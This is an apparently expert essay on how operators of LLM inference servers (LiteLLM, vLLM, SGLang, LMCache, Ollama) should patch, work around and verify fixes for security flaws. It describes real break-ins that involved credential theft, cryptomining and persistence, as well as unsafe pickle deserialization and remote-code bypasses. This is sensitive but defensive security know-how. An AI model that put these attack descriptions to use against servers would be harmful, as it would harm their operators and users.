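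The LiteLLM attack came 36 hours and 7 minutes after the advisory entered GitHub's main database, and a little over five days after the advisory appeared on the project's own page. Figures for software in general also show attackers getting faster. These figures cover the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*) and how soon a flaw enters the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (Rapid7, *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways*, 2026). Meanwhile, Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations found that organisations are taking longer to patch the flaws on that list, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

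| Measure | Earlier | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time from patch to first exploitation | 63 days (2018); −1 day (2024) | −7 days | Help Net Security |
| Median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5.0 days | Rapid7 |
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days | CyberScoop |
| Share of flaws on CISA's list that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% | CyberScoop |

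The figure of −7 days is a poor argument for patching quickly. A negative value means that attackers were using the flaw before a patch existed, when no operator could have installed one. The figure is also a mean, which can hide a lot of variation, and it covers only flaws that attackers did exploit. Mandiant discusses it in connection with routers and other network devices, which differ in many ways from inference servers.

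VulnCheck found that 29% of the exploited flaws it counted in 2025 came under attack on or before the day their CVE record appeared (quoted in SafeBreach, 2026). For the other 71%, the first known attack came later, so a fast operator had at least some chance to fix the flaw first.

Rapid7's median of five days may overstate the time to the first attack, because CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence of exploitation, which may come well after that attack. The comparison with the 43 days that organisations take to patch is also rough, because Verizon starts counting when an organisation detects the flaw on its own systems. Even so, the gap is too large for these differences in method to explain.

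Slow patching leaves many flaws open to attack. SafeBreach cites a finding by Qualys, a vulnerability-scanning company, that 63% of critical flaws on the list of exploited vulnerabilities were still open after seven days. Data from the testing company Edgescan suggest that software like the serving layer takes longer than average to fix. In 2024, critical and high-severity flaws took 74.3 days to repair in applications and APIs, compared with 54.8 days in devices and networks.

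Part of the reason is volume. The median organisation had to patch 16 flaws from CISA's list in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. In IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's study, says it is easy to ask why people can't just patch faster.

Attackers are also looking for AI services specifically. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a 90-day experiment in which the security company Wiz ran decoys of many such services. The decoys drew sustained attacks, including attempts to pull credentials from running systems. Obscurity doesn't seem to help much, judging by LMDeploy. It had 7,798 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, while the best-known engines have about ten times as many.

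### What attackers took from a LiteLLM gateway

Decoys hold nothing of value, so evidence for the fourth premise has to come from a real victim. Microsoft describes one in detail, and its investigators have high confidence that the attackers got in through a LiteLLM gateway that was open to the internet. The attackers probably combined CVE-2026-42271, which lets a logged-in user run commands on the server, with CVE-2026-48710, a defect in the web framework Starlette that can let an attacker skip the login.

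The attackers' commands ran as part of the gateway process, so they could read the secrets it had received at startup. These included keys for model providers, the gateway's master key, and the address and password of its database. The attackers sent these secrets to their own server, then used the database password to copy the tables of model settings and virtual keys (the keys a gateway issues to its users).

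They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software and deleted rival miners' scheduled tasks. To be able to return, they added their own login key to a service account and locked their files against deletion.

Microsoft found that intruders also sought credentials at the other two services, RAGFlow and Kestra. RAGFlow lets a model search a company's documents, and Kestra automates workflows. At Kestra, the intruder read secrets belonging to neighbouring containers and also mined cryptocurrency.

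The gateway's owner therefore lost provider keys, customers' virtual keys, configuration data and computing power. Microsoft does not report that the attackers took any prompts, although anyone in control of a gateway is well placed to read them. It also gives no date for the break-in, so the case doesn't show how long the owner had left the flaws unpatched. The case strongly supports the premise about what these servers hold, but it doesn't show how much of the loss a faster patch would have prevented.

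### How much a day of delay adds

A little arithmetic shows how the risk builds up. Let *h* be the chance that an attacker breaks into a given unpatched server on a given day, assuming nobody has done so yet. If *h* stays the same, the chance of at least one break-in over *d* days is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*d*

If *h* is 1%, a value chosen only for illustration, *P* is about 5% over five days and about 35% over the 43 days that organisations typically need.

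In reality *h* changes over time. It is low while nobody knows about the flaw, probably rises when the fix becomes public, and can jump when an advisory enters a widely watched database. It also varies by server. It may stay close to zero for a server that accepts connections only from the same machine, but could be far above 1% for an unprotected gateway on the internet in the days after a detailed advisory. An operator deciding how long to test should therefore care less about the total length of the window than about *h* on the days spent testing.

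This also explains why the three delays call for different remedies. A maintainer who needs another week before release prolongs a period when *h* is usually low, but an operator's extra week after the advisory comes when *h* is likely to be at its highest.

### Objections

An attempt on a decoy is not a breach. Clark describes the LiteLLM attack as a fast and precise attempt, not a confirmed compromise, and Sysdig saw nobody use a stolen key. The companies that publish such findings also sell protection against such attacks, and have little reason to report decoys that nobody attacked.

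A decoy can show how soon attackers try, and an attempt that fails against a decoy might succeed against a real server. In the RAGFlow break-in, Microsoft first saw the service fetch an address that the attacker had supplied, which looked like the probing Sysdig recorded at LMDeploy. Several days later, the attacker was running code in the same service. This case is a reason not to dismiss probes as harmless, although one case can't establish how often they lead to break-ins.

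The Ollama flaw fits the argument less well. Its fix was public for about two months, the attack needed no login, and many servers were reachable. If attackers routinely worked out flaws from unannounced fixes, someone would probably have exploited this one. Yet CISA's assessment in the CVE record, dated 4 May, lists no known exploitation.

That assessment is weaker evidence than it seems, because CISA made it 70 minutes after the record was published, too early to reflect anything attackers did with the notice. According to Indusface, the attack leaves no error in the server's logs, so victims may not have noticed it. Indusface also reports that exploit code is now public. Still, the case suggests that attackers learn much more from an advisory than from a fix alone, and the first premise is better supported for advisories.

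Fixing a flaw quietly protects only the people who happen to update. When the notice finally comes, everybody else is still unpatched and attackers have a full description of the flaw. Cyera had warned Ollama about this.

The strongest practical objection is that many severe flaws don't affect most servers. The llama.cpp flaw has a score of 9.8, but it doesn't affect anyone who runs the engine on a single machine and has never started the optional component. The project's documentation calls that component "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. According to VulnCheck, another llama.cpp flaw lets strangers run code only if the operator has turned on a feature that puts an idle server to sleep.

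Exploitation is also rare overall. Rapid7 confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed flaws with scores of 7 or more in 2025, twice as many as the year before but only 0.8% of those disclosed. An operator that treated every severe advisory like LMDeploy's would soon exhaust its staff with overnight work, almost always on flaws with no confirmed attacks. Each hurried update could also break the service.

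The argument therefore works best for flaws that a stranger can reach without logging in when the server runs in the operator's own configuration. The LMDeploy and LiteLLM flaws both fit that description on an internet-facing server. Checking this can take minutes, much less time than testing a patch, so it makes sense to check as soon as the advisory appears.

### What a patch cannot undo

A patch stops attackers from using the flaw again but does not recover data they have already copied. An operator can make stolen keys worthless by replacing them, but cannot do the same for stolen prompts. If an employee pasted a customer's contract into an Ollama assistant in March and an attacker read it from memory, upgrading in May does not make the contract secret again.

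The same is true of output from tools. Cyera points out that engineers often connect Ollama to tools such as Claude Code, a coding assistant, whose output then passes through the server's memory. Indusface says everything the server has processed since its last restart is at risk. That is an upper limit, because programs overwrite memory as they reuse it, but an operator has no good way to tell which data was still in memory when an attacker read it.

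Because of this uncertainty, Clark advises owners of exposed LiteLLM gateways to replace every key in the database even if they have no proof of theft. LiteLLM does not tie a key to a network address by default, so a stolen one works from anywhere. Clark also suggests checking the model providers' bills for traffic from unfamiliar addresses, since that may be the first sign that someone is using a stolen key.

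The operator has to remove any intruder before replacing the keys. In the RAGFlow case, the attacker had changed the program's startup files to capture each provider key as an administrator entered it, and this change could survive a restart. An operator who patched over the altered files and then entered new keys could have exposed those to the attacker too. Similarly, upgrading LiteLLM would not have removed the login key that attackers had added to the machine.

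To find out whether anyone exploited the flaw, the operator has to search logs from the whole exposure window, including the time before the announcement. Kutscher warns that the usual 90-day log retention is too short for intrusions that go unnoticed for longer. In the Ollama case, 88 days passed between Cyera's report and the publication of the CVE record, so an operator who kept 90 days of logs and first searched them a week after publication would have lost the logs from the first few days after the report.

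## When a vulnerability counts as fixed

Maintainers usually call a flaw fixed once they have released a corrected version. For an operator, "released" is only one of four states a repair can be in.

| State | What the operator can rely on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A workaround is in place | The known way to use the flaw no longer works, or works for fewer people | The flawed code is still running, and an attacker may find another way to reach it |
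| The code is patched | A version without the flaw exists | The operator's servers may still run the old one |
| Every replica runs the patch | Nobody can use the flaw on this service any more | Stolen keys still work, and an intruder may still be inside |
| The damage is repaired | Intruders are out, exposed keys are useless, and the people affected know | Copied prompts stay copied |

Only the last state is full remediation. An operator who can install a patch within the hour may never need a workaround. The order of the other steps still matters, because an attacker can steal the replacement keys if the server still has the flaw.

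"Patched" can mean that developers have merged a fix into the main branch, the shared copy of the code they work on, or that they have included it in a numbered release, which happens later. PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026) lists two security fixes that SGLang's developers had announced for version 1.0 but that were missing when it came out on 4 December. One adds API-key support to SGLang's server for diffusion models, which typically generate images. The other blocks media links to private addresses, which closes the kind of hole that an attacker probed in LMDeploy. Anyone who relied on the announcement and upgraded that day would have wrongly believed that both problems were fixed.

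### How patched flaws survive

A model repository on Hugging Face can contain Python code as well as weights. If the serving engine runs that code, whoever wrote it can take over the serving process, so vLLM has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that lets operators refuse to run it. vLLM's developers had already fixed two flaws in this protection, CVE-2025-66448 and CVE-2026-22807, when a third was found. According to Rapid7, vLLM's files for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, hardcoded the setting to "true", so vLLM ran the repository's code even for operators who had explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to "false". The earlier fixes did not help because these files loaded code by a separate route.

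The flaw has a score of 8.8, and an attack succeeds only if someone loads a malicious model. Version 0.14.1, which fixed the image flaw and the faulty link check, still contained this flaw.

Two CVE numbers almost certainly refer to this defect. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* names the two model families, while NVD's record for CVE-2026-27893 describes, without naming the families, two model files in which the same fixed value overrides the same setting. The duplication could mislead a team that tracks repairs by CVE number. Rapid7's description mentions only version 0.14.1, but NVD gives the full range, from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.18.0.

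NVD's record dates from 26 March 2026 and lists separate fixed images for Red Hat's 3.2 and 3.3 product lines. If their build numbers are timestamps, as they appear to be, the fixed images for Nvidia GPUs date from 19 May for 3.2 and 8 April for 3.3. Red Hat added an advisory to the record as late as 10 July. Red Hat's 3.4.0 images for TPU and Gaudi chips contain older vLLM versions that also fall within the affected range, so an operator would need to check whether Red Hat had patched those images separately.

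The underlying weakness is that the code in each model file determined whether the setting took effect. Developers regularly add support for new models, and any new file can repeat the mistake. SGLang's developers have adopted a general rule against this. From version 1.0, the engine must not proceed if it can't apply a setting that the user has chosen, and silently changing the value counts as a bug. PyTorchKR counts five known violations in 1.0.0. They affect things like memory use and sampling, not security, but they show how hard it is to enforce such a rule in an existing engine.

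A flaw can also survive by spreading to other projects. In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) of Oligo Security found the same unsafe way of passing messages in several inference engines. The engines' processes communicated through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and packed their messages with pickle, a Python format that can hold code that runs when the message is unpacked. The connections required no login, so anyone who could reach one could run commands on the server. Lumelsky found that developers had copied whole files between projects, and SGLang's vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

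| Software | Remedy | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | JSON, a format that holds only data, in place of pickle | October 2024 |
| vLLM | A newer engine without the flaw as the default | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | A check (HMAC) that the sender knows a secret key | May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | MessagePack, a compact data format, in place of pickle | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | As of November 2025 |
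| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system | None | As of November 2025 |

These remedies differ in strength. Replacing pickle removes the dangerous step. NVIDIA's check blocks outsiders only while the key stays secret. Changing vLLM's default left the flaw unfixed for operators who had chosen the old engine, V0. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), the flaw affects only V0 deployments that split a model across several machines, a setup the developers did not expect to be common.

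vLLM also had the same problem in other components. One was its connection to Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between machines. According to OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025), that flaw scored the maximum of 10.0 but did not affect servers without the Mooncake integration.

The pattern persisted after Lumelsky's findings. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes it in LMDeploy versions from 0.9.2 up to, but not including, 0.16.0. LMDeploy checked that each message was of the expected type only after unpacking it, by which time any hidden code had already run. In October 2026, LMCache, which stores and shares KV caches for engines such as vLLM, turned out to have a similar flaw. It is unclear whether these developers copied the pattern or arrived at it independently, but the answer makes little difference to an operator.

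Finally, part of a flaw may lie in a library that the engine's developers don't maintain, as with the media decoder in vLLM's image flaw. vLLM's patch dealt only with the leaked memory address, so an operator has to check separately that the decoder includes a fix for CVE-2025-9951, the overflow that Red Hat says the attack depends on.

### Testing that the hole is closed

Let *R* be the set of routes by which outside input can reach a dangerous operation, such as running code from a model repository. Let *B* be the set of routes that the patch blocks. The hole is closed only if

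*R* ⊆ *B*

that is, if the patch blocks every route. An attack report normally describes one member of *R*. The vLLM developers' earlier fixes may well have blocked the routes in their reports, while the two model files offered others.

Testing starts with the reported trigger, the input that sets off the flaw. The operator replays it in staging on the new build and, as a control, on the old one, both with production settings. If the trigger fails on both, the test does not show whether the patch works, because something else may be blocking the attack. For example, vLLM's image flaw would not show up on a staging server without a video model. If the trigger works on both, the patch is incomplete or was left out of the build.

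An operator can test a fix with a harmless trigger. For the `trust_remote_code` fix, the trigger can be a model of the affected type, loaded from a private repository whose code only writes a line to a log. For unsafe links, it can be a link to a dummy internal service that records incoming connections. That record is better evidence than the reply to the client, since a server may return an error after it has already made the connection.

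Memory corruption is harder to replay, and researchers often withhold the details, as Wiz did for part of the Triton attack. An operator may then have to rely on the regression test the maintainers published with the patch, if there is one, and confirm that the build contains the patched code.

The next step is to try variants, inputs that differ from the trigger in ways the patch's author may have overlooked. Earlier failures are a guide to which variants to try. vLLM's first check on links failed on backslashes, and its protection against repository code failed for particular model families. This testing is easier for an operator than for the maintainers, who must consider every supported model and feature. A company that serves three models needs to test the setting only with those three, and again when it adds a fourth.

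Variants should include malformed input, because a patched server can reject an attack and then crash. According to *CVE-2026-76850*, an analysis of the LMDeploy flaw, the fixed code logs and skips messages that don't fit the expected format, so they can't stop the process that receives them. Security features should also be tested with malformed input. The cache salt protects customers from the timing attack on vLLM's cache, but The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that a malformed salt could crash vLLM before version 0.30.0 if the server used LMCache's multiprocess connector.

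Replaying and varying inputs can only test routes that someone has thought of, but searching the source code can find others. Cyberwarzone suggests looking for `pickle.loads`, which unpacks pickle data, and `recv_pyobj`, the ZeroMQ function that calls it. LMCache packed its messages with MessagePack, the format that Modular had adopted as a remedy, but one type of message contained pickle data. A search for `recv_pyobj` alone would probably have missed it, and so would a reviewer who assumed that code using MessagePack was safe.

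Language models can look for a dangerous pattern even when the code doesn't contain a telltale word. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at Wiz used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source for features that pass users' input to something that executes it. They found multiple problems, including a way to run commands as root, the account with full control of a machine. This is good evidence that such a search can find real flaws, though it doesn't show how many the search missed. An operator without time for any of this can at least watch the advisories of related projects, as someone running SGLang in May 2025 had good reason to do with vLLM's.

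The last test is to confirm what each replica in the running service is running, including replicas that an automatic scaling system started from an older image. Checking version numbers is a useful first step, but it can miss a flaw if the advisory's list of affected versions is incomplete. One example is CVE-2026-10813, a minor weak-hash flaw in LMCache that requires local access. An early notice in GitLab's advisory database listed only versions up to 0.4.6, but OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* quotes a contributor who confirmed that the faulty function was still present in 0.4.7 through 0.5.4. An operator on 0.4.7 could therefore have passed a version check based on the early notice while still running the faulty code.

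A more reliable method is to compare image digests. A digest is a fingerprint computed from an image's contents, so two images with the same digest contain the same software. If every replica's digest matches that of the image that passed the staging tests, the test results apply to every replica. The operator also has to check the settings that a fix depends on, such as vLLM's list of approved domains.

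### When no patch exists

Operators of LMCache faced this problem on 7 October 2026, when the security company JFrog published CVE-2026-105192, a flaw with a severity score of 9.8. The latest stable version, 0.5.5, and the release candidates (trial versions) of 0.5.6 were still vulnerable. The flaw had been in LMCache since version 0.3.9, released a year earlier.

The vulnerability affects LMCache's multiprocess mode, in which LMCache runs as a separate server shared by several engine processes. The server accepted messages without a login and unpacked pickle data before checking the message's type. An attacker could therefore run commands by sending a single message, and those commands ran as root in the project's official images.

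A single setting determined whether a stranger could send that message. By default, the cache server accepts connections only from its own machine. To share a cache among several machines, an operator gives the server an address that the others can reach. LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, configured the server to listen on every network interface. Operators who copied the example therefore exposed their servers to at least the rest of their cluster, perhaps without thinking about the setting.

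JFrog's main recommendation was to isolate the cache server by keeping it on the local machine or a trusted cluster network. Restricting it to the local machine blocks remote attackers but also prevents machines from sharing the cache. A firewall preserves the sharing, but any machine it lets through can still run commands on the server. An intruder who has broken into one engine process could therefore take over the cache server as well.

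The setting itself may not work as expected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a vLLM component that let operators specify a private address. PyTorch, the machine-learning library it uses, applied that address only to outgoing connections and still listened on every network interface. PyTorch's developers considered this intentional, so vLLM had to add a workaround. Operators should therefore try to connect from a machine that ought to be blocked, rather than only read the configuration file.

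**Disabling the feature** is usually the most complete workaround. LMCache doesn't open the vulnerable port when it runs inside a single vLLM process. But cached data on the separate server survives if the engine crashes, according to LMCache's package page. Turning that server off may make the service slower or more expensive, and a colleague who sees only the slowdown may turn it back on. Sometimes the affected feature is the product itself, so a company that sells video analysis can't respond to the image flaw by refusing videos.

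Disabling a feature also works only if the software obeys the setting, and vLLM's model files ignored it. Red Hat advises operators to work around that flaw without relying on the setting, by loading only trusted models and blocking access to untrusted repositories.

Operators could not quickly protect LMCache by turning on authentication, because the vulnerable connection did not support it. Requiring an API key at the gateway would not have stopped an attacker who could connect directly to the cache server.

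An existing login may be weak. Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, and Shriki reports that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no key. A separate flaw, CVE-2026-59822, let an arbitrary token open a valid session, and Wiz confirmed it on hundreds of gateways. A login also doesn't stop a paying customer from attacking the service.

Authenticating the ZeroMQ connection would not have fixed the vulnerability in LMDeploy, because an attacker could choose which machine the engine connected to. The engine would have authenticated itself to the attacker's machine.

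An upgrade can remove protections that an operator relies on. SGLang 1.0 replaces the project's earlier gateway with a new router that, according to PyTorchKR, doesn't check clients' API keys, limit request rates or encrypt connections. An operator who moves to the new router has to provide these protections some other way.

**Outbound filtering** limits which addresses a server can contact. It is particularly useful against the `trust_remote_code` flaw, because the engine normally has to download the malicious repository first. It won't help if the model is already on disk or in an approved internal store. It does less against the LMCache flaw, because the attacker's code arrives in an incoming message. The filter can hinder theft, as it would for the Ollama flaw, but the code can still delete files, read other customers' cached data or attack machines the filter lets the server contact.

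These measures don't replace a patch, but together they can make the wait for one tolerable. For LMCache, the best choice was probably to stop sharing the cache between machines wherever the service could run without sharing, and to use a strict firewall elsewhere.

A fix arrived within nine days. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), an advisory record dated 16 October, lists 0.5.6 as the first fixed version, and LMCache's announcement confirms it. The new version no longer unpacks pickle data and accepts only listed data types. The official containers no longer run as root, which limits the damage if someone finds another flaw. By 12 November the project had released 0.5.7.post1.

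Operators could still get the upgrade wrong in several ways. The release candidates of 0.5.6 remain vulnerable, but a check that looks only for "0.5.6" at the start of the version number would accept them. The new version also uses a different message format, so old engine processes probably can't communicate with a new cache server, and operators would have to update both together. The project changed its example deployments to accept only local connections, but this doesn't change copies that operators made earlier.

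Keeping the network restrictions after upgrading also makes sense. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six more reports about LMCache, alleging among other things that strangers could read customers' cached data and run commands through other services. As of 7 October, the maintainers had not confirmed any of them. The reports may be wrong, but keeping an existing firewall rule takes little effort.

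### Repairing the damage

Once every replica runs the patch and any intruder is out, the operator should replace all the keys and other credentials that the vulnerable process could read, since an attacker may have taken them. These often include more than the keys in the process's own configuration. Shriki, for example, got from the LiteLLM gateway to the cloud permissions of the machine it ran on. Replacing only the model providers' keys would have left an attacker with those permissions.

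Installing an update can itself expose keys. In October 2026 attackers put malware into version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM, in both the Python package and the Docker image. Markovic (2026) reports in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* that the malware stole cloud logins, developers' secrets and AI keys, so anyone who installed that version has to replace all of these even after moving to a clean one.

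To replace a key, the operator issues a new one, gives it to every replica, cancels the old key and checks that the provider rejects it. The replicas usually need another restart before the old key is cancelled, because many programs read their keys only when they start. If the operator cancels the old key before that restart, the service goes down. Replacing the key achieves nothing until the old one is cancelled, because the old one still works.

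The logs may show whether an attacker used the flaw, but JFrog's advisory gave LMCache operators no specific signs to look for. Cyberwarzone suggests general signs of attacks through pickle: unexpected programs started by the Python process, new executable files and unusual outgoing connections. These signs are more useful on an inference server than on an office computer because the server normally does the same few things. An attacker with root access can alter the logs on the machine, so records kept elsewhere, such as the network's connection logs, are more reliable. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety if nobody was recording these events at the time.

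Notifying users is part of the repair because only they know whether their prompts contained a database password or an unpublished contract, and only they can change the password or warn the other party. The notice therefore needs to give the dates of the exposure and the kinds of data involved. Notification may also be a legal duty. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally requires organisations to report a personal-data breach to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. They must generally also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

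It is hard to decide whether to notify customers when a server was open to attack but shows no sign of one. Proof may never appear, especially after a flaw like Ollama's that leaves no error in the logs. But if operators warned customers after every exposure, customers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A reasonable compromise is to notify customers when strangers could reach the flaw and the logs lack the detail to rule out theft, and to say plainly that the operator doesn't know whether anyone took their data.

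## What a staging test must reproduce

A staging test can reveal a fault only if staging meets the conditions under which the fault appears. Let *C* be the set of conditions that a fault needs, such as a certain chip, a certain setting and two requests arriving together, and let *S* be the set of conditions that staging provides. The fault can show up only if

*C* ⊆ *S*

Staging is faithful if it reproduces every production condition that a fault could depend on. Nobody knows which conditions matter for an undiscovered fault, so operators have to copy production broadly: the build and its runtime flags, the hardware, the model, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a shared model for one task or customer), the batching and cache settings, and the load.

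### A security check that vanishes

CVE-2026-41523 in vLLM shows how a single flag can invalidate a test. Some cross-encoders (models that score pairs of texts) name an activation function, a small mathematical function used inside the network, in their configuration file. vLLM imports and runs whatever the name refers to, so a malicious name could make it run other code. To prevent this, vLLM checked that the name began with `torch.nn.modules.`, the part of the PyTorch library that contains such functions.

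The check was an `assert` statement, which programmers use mainly to catch their own mistakes. Python skips these statements in optimised mode, which an operator turns on with the option `-O` or the environment variable `PYTHONOPTIMIZE=1`. vLLM therefore refused a model with a forbidden name in normal mode, but in optimised mode it loaded the model and ran the attacker's code. NVD lists 0.22.0 as the first fixed version.

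Suppose a team wants to know whether its older version of vLLM is exposed. In staging, where Python runs in normal mode, it loads a harmless model whose configuration names a forbidden function. vLLM rejects the model, so the team decides that the upgrade can wait. But production sets `PYTHONOPTIMIZE=1`, which removes the check. Running the same test on the patched version would have shown that the test couldn't distinguish the two versions, because both reject the model in normal mode.

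Comparing image digests would not have caught the difference in optimisation mode, because an operator can set `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` when starting the container. Staging should therefore use production's start command and environment variables as well as its image. Operators can check the mode directly by reading `sys.flags.optimize` inside the running process, which is 0 in normal mode. If a test script compares results with plain `assert` statements, running it in optimised mode removes those comparisons too, so the script passes even when the results are wrong.

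The danger to most operators was probably small. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50140 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which says the victim also had to load a malicious cross-encoder from Hugging Face. The flaw is scored 7.5. The advisory says that the use of optimised mode in production is documented, but gives no figures. It suggests replacing the assertion with an ordinary check that raises an error in both modes. It also warns that about 20 places in vLLM's code call the same import function, which does no checking of its own. A similar flaw could therefore appear elsewhere, so operators who use optimised mode have a lasting reason to test in it.

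### Hardware, models and combinations of features

Using a smaller or simpler model in staging can hide a fault in the same way. GitLab describes a vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-55514, that lets one kind of request shut down the whole server. This happens only if the model uses M-RoPE, a method of encoding positions in images and video as well as text, so a staging server with a text-only model would not crash. The crash comes from a failed assertion, so in optimised mode the engine might continue with bad data instead.

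A staging test must also reproduce how production splits the model across GPUs. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 faults in vLLM and SGLang that made answers worse without producing an error message. Llama 4 lost accuracy in vLLM under tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several GPUs. Qwen3.5-4B gave wrong results in SGLang under pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different GPUs, because one part of the pipeline never loaded the output layer's weights. A staging server with a single GPU would probably have answered correctly in both cases.

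Substitutes for the right hardware often don't work. Gu and colleagues left 24 known faults out of their benchmark, 16 of them because they required particular chips or models too large for the team's machines.

Optional features cause trouble mostly in combination. Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KVGuard*, studied 37 faults in how vLLM and SGLang manage the KV cache, 29 from the projects' histories and eight that they discovered themselves. An engine divides the cache into blocks and keeps a table of the blocks that belong to each request. Most of the faults let a request use the wrong block, or use a block at the wrong time. These four give an idea of the range:

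| Engine | Features in use | Fault | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Processing long prompts in pieces; CUDA graphs (recorded sequences of GPU operations) | Empty rows in a batch wrote into other requests' blocks | 30 of 64 answers changed |
| SGLang | Preparing the next batch while the current one runs | One batch read the cache under limits meant for another | 8 of 8 answers changed in one run, 6 of 8 in another |
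| vLLM | Speculative decoding; loading cached data from another engine | A request waited for memory although blocks were free | The request never got an answer |
| SGLang | Attention limited to recent text in some layers; CUDA graphs | An empty row overwrote a cache entry in use | None |

Ten features that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. An operator has to test only the ones it runs, which is a good reason to copy the production configuration exactly instead of starting from the defaults.

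### Faults that do not crash the engine

The simplest staging test sends some requests and checks that the server is still running, so it can miss bugs that don't cause a crash. Liu and colleagues examined 929 bugs in five engines (llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM) and sorted them into 28 root causes. Over 35% of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash.

For staging, the relevant share is higher. The total includes bugs in installing the engine, nearly all of which were crashes, and bugs in converting models to another format. An operator would usually run into those before sending the first test request. In the phase of loading and serving models, 301 of 664 symptoms, or about 45%, were something other than a crash. Each kind needs its own check:

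| Symptom while loading or serving | Bugs | What a test has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 363 | See whether the process is still running |
| Unexpected output | 121 | Compare answers with a reference |
| A feature fails | 93 | Use every feature that customers use |
| Abnormal performance | 53 | Measure latency, throughput and memory |
| Hang | 30 | Set a time limit for each request |
| Silent internal error | 4 | Inspect the engine's internal state |

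These figures probably understate the silent faults. Liu and colleagues used closed GitHub bug reports, and users are more likely to report a crash than an answer that is slightly worse than it should be. The data also end in December 2024, and engines have gained many features since.

Crash tests are still worth having. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) reports that the most common root cause of bugs in vLLM, at 48%, was API misuse, which means calling a library's functions incorrectly. Such mistakes are highly likely to cause a crash.

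The causes that Liu and colleagues found are another reason for a staging test to copy production closely. Just over half were problems with the environment, such as an incompatible chip or library version, or with the configuration. Most of the rest were errors in the engine's own functions.

Of 102 bugs that affected the generated text, 37 produced garbled characters, 15 produced answers of the wrong length and 13 produced endless repetition. Simple automatic checks could flag many of these 65 without a correct answer to compare against. The others produced meaningless text, or produced different answers even though the user had turned off all randomness.

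Fluent wrong answers are much harder to catch. Gu and colleagues describe a fault in vLLM that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on a common benchmark. In one example, the model added up a food order correctly item by item, then gave a total of $100 instead of $29. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that vLLM was limiting attention to recent text in every layer instead of only some.

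To find such faults, a test has to compare the engine with an implementation that people trust. An exact match is too much to ask, because engines store numbers with few digits to save memory, and rounding errors build up differently in each program. Gu and colleagues therefore measure the engine's error relative to the error that rounding alone would cause:

*R* = ‖*X* − *Y*‖ / (‖*X*′ − *Y*‖ + *ε*)

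*X* is what one component of the engine computes, *X*′ is what the trusted implementation computes at similarly low precision, and *Y* is what the trusted implementation computes at full precision. The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero. If rounding moves the trusted result by 0.02, *R* is about 1 when the engine is off by 0.021 and about 10 when it is off by 0.2.

Gu and colleagues treat a ratio above 1.5 as a sign of a fault. In their tests, 99% of correct components stayed below 1.41, while faulty ones ranged from 3.13 to more than 1,000. However, the tests covered a small set of known faults. The method also needs a reproducible difference, so it is less suited to faults that depend on several requests overlapping.

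### Testing many requests at once

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a tool for finding faults that arise from such overlaps. GRIEF is a fuzzer, a program that automatically tries many varied inputs and builds on those that cause trouble. Each input is a timed trace, a list of what several clients do and when. For example, one client might send a long prompt, 5 milliseconds later a second might send a prompt with the same opening, and 40 milliseconds after that the first might cancel its request.

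GRIEF works in a loop:

1. It runs a trace against a live server and records latency, results, resource use and events in the KV cache.
2. It changes the trace by shifting the timing, by adding or removing requests, cancellations and disconnections, or by splicing parts of several traces together. It may, for instance, put a stretch that fills the cache just before a burst of requests.
3. It checks the server's behaviour for timeouts, stalls, slow first tokens, corrupted answers and cache memory that never becomes free again.
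4. It replays suspicious traces under controlled conditions with randomness turned off, to see whether the problem comes back.
5. If the replay gives a different answer, it uses the model's probabilities to decide whether the difference is a fault.

Prompts in the same "family" have identical text in every run, so a change in the answer can't come from a change in the prompt.

The last step is necessary because even a correct server may give different answers to the same prompt. The other requests in the batch can affect the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the change in rounding can alter which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

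GRIEF looks at the first position where the two answers differ. Let *a* be the token in the original answer, *b* the token in the replay, and *L* the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a token at that position during the replay. The replayed token's advantage is

Δ = *L*(*b*) − *L*(*a*)

GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near tie if *a* is among the *N* most likely tokens and Δ is below a tolerance *ε*. Otherwise it reports a fault.

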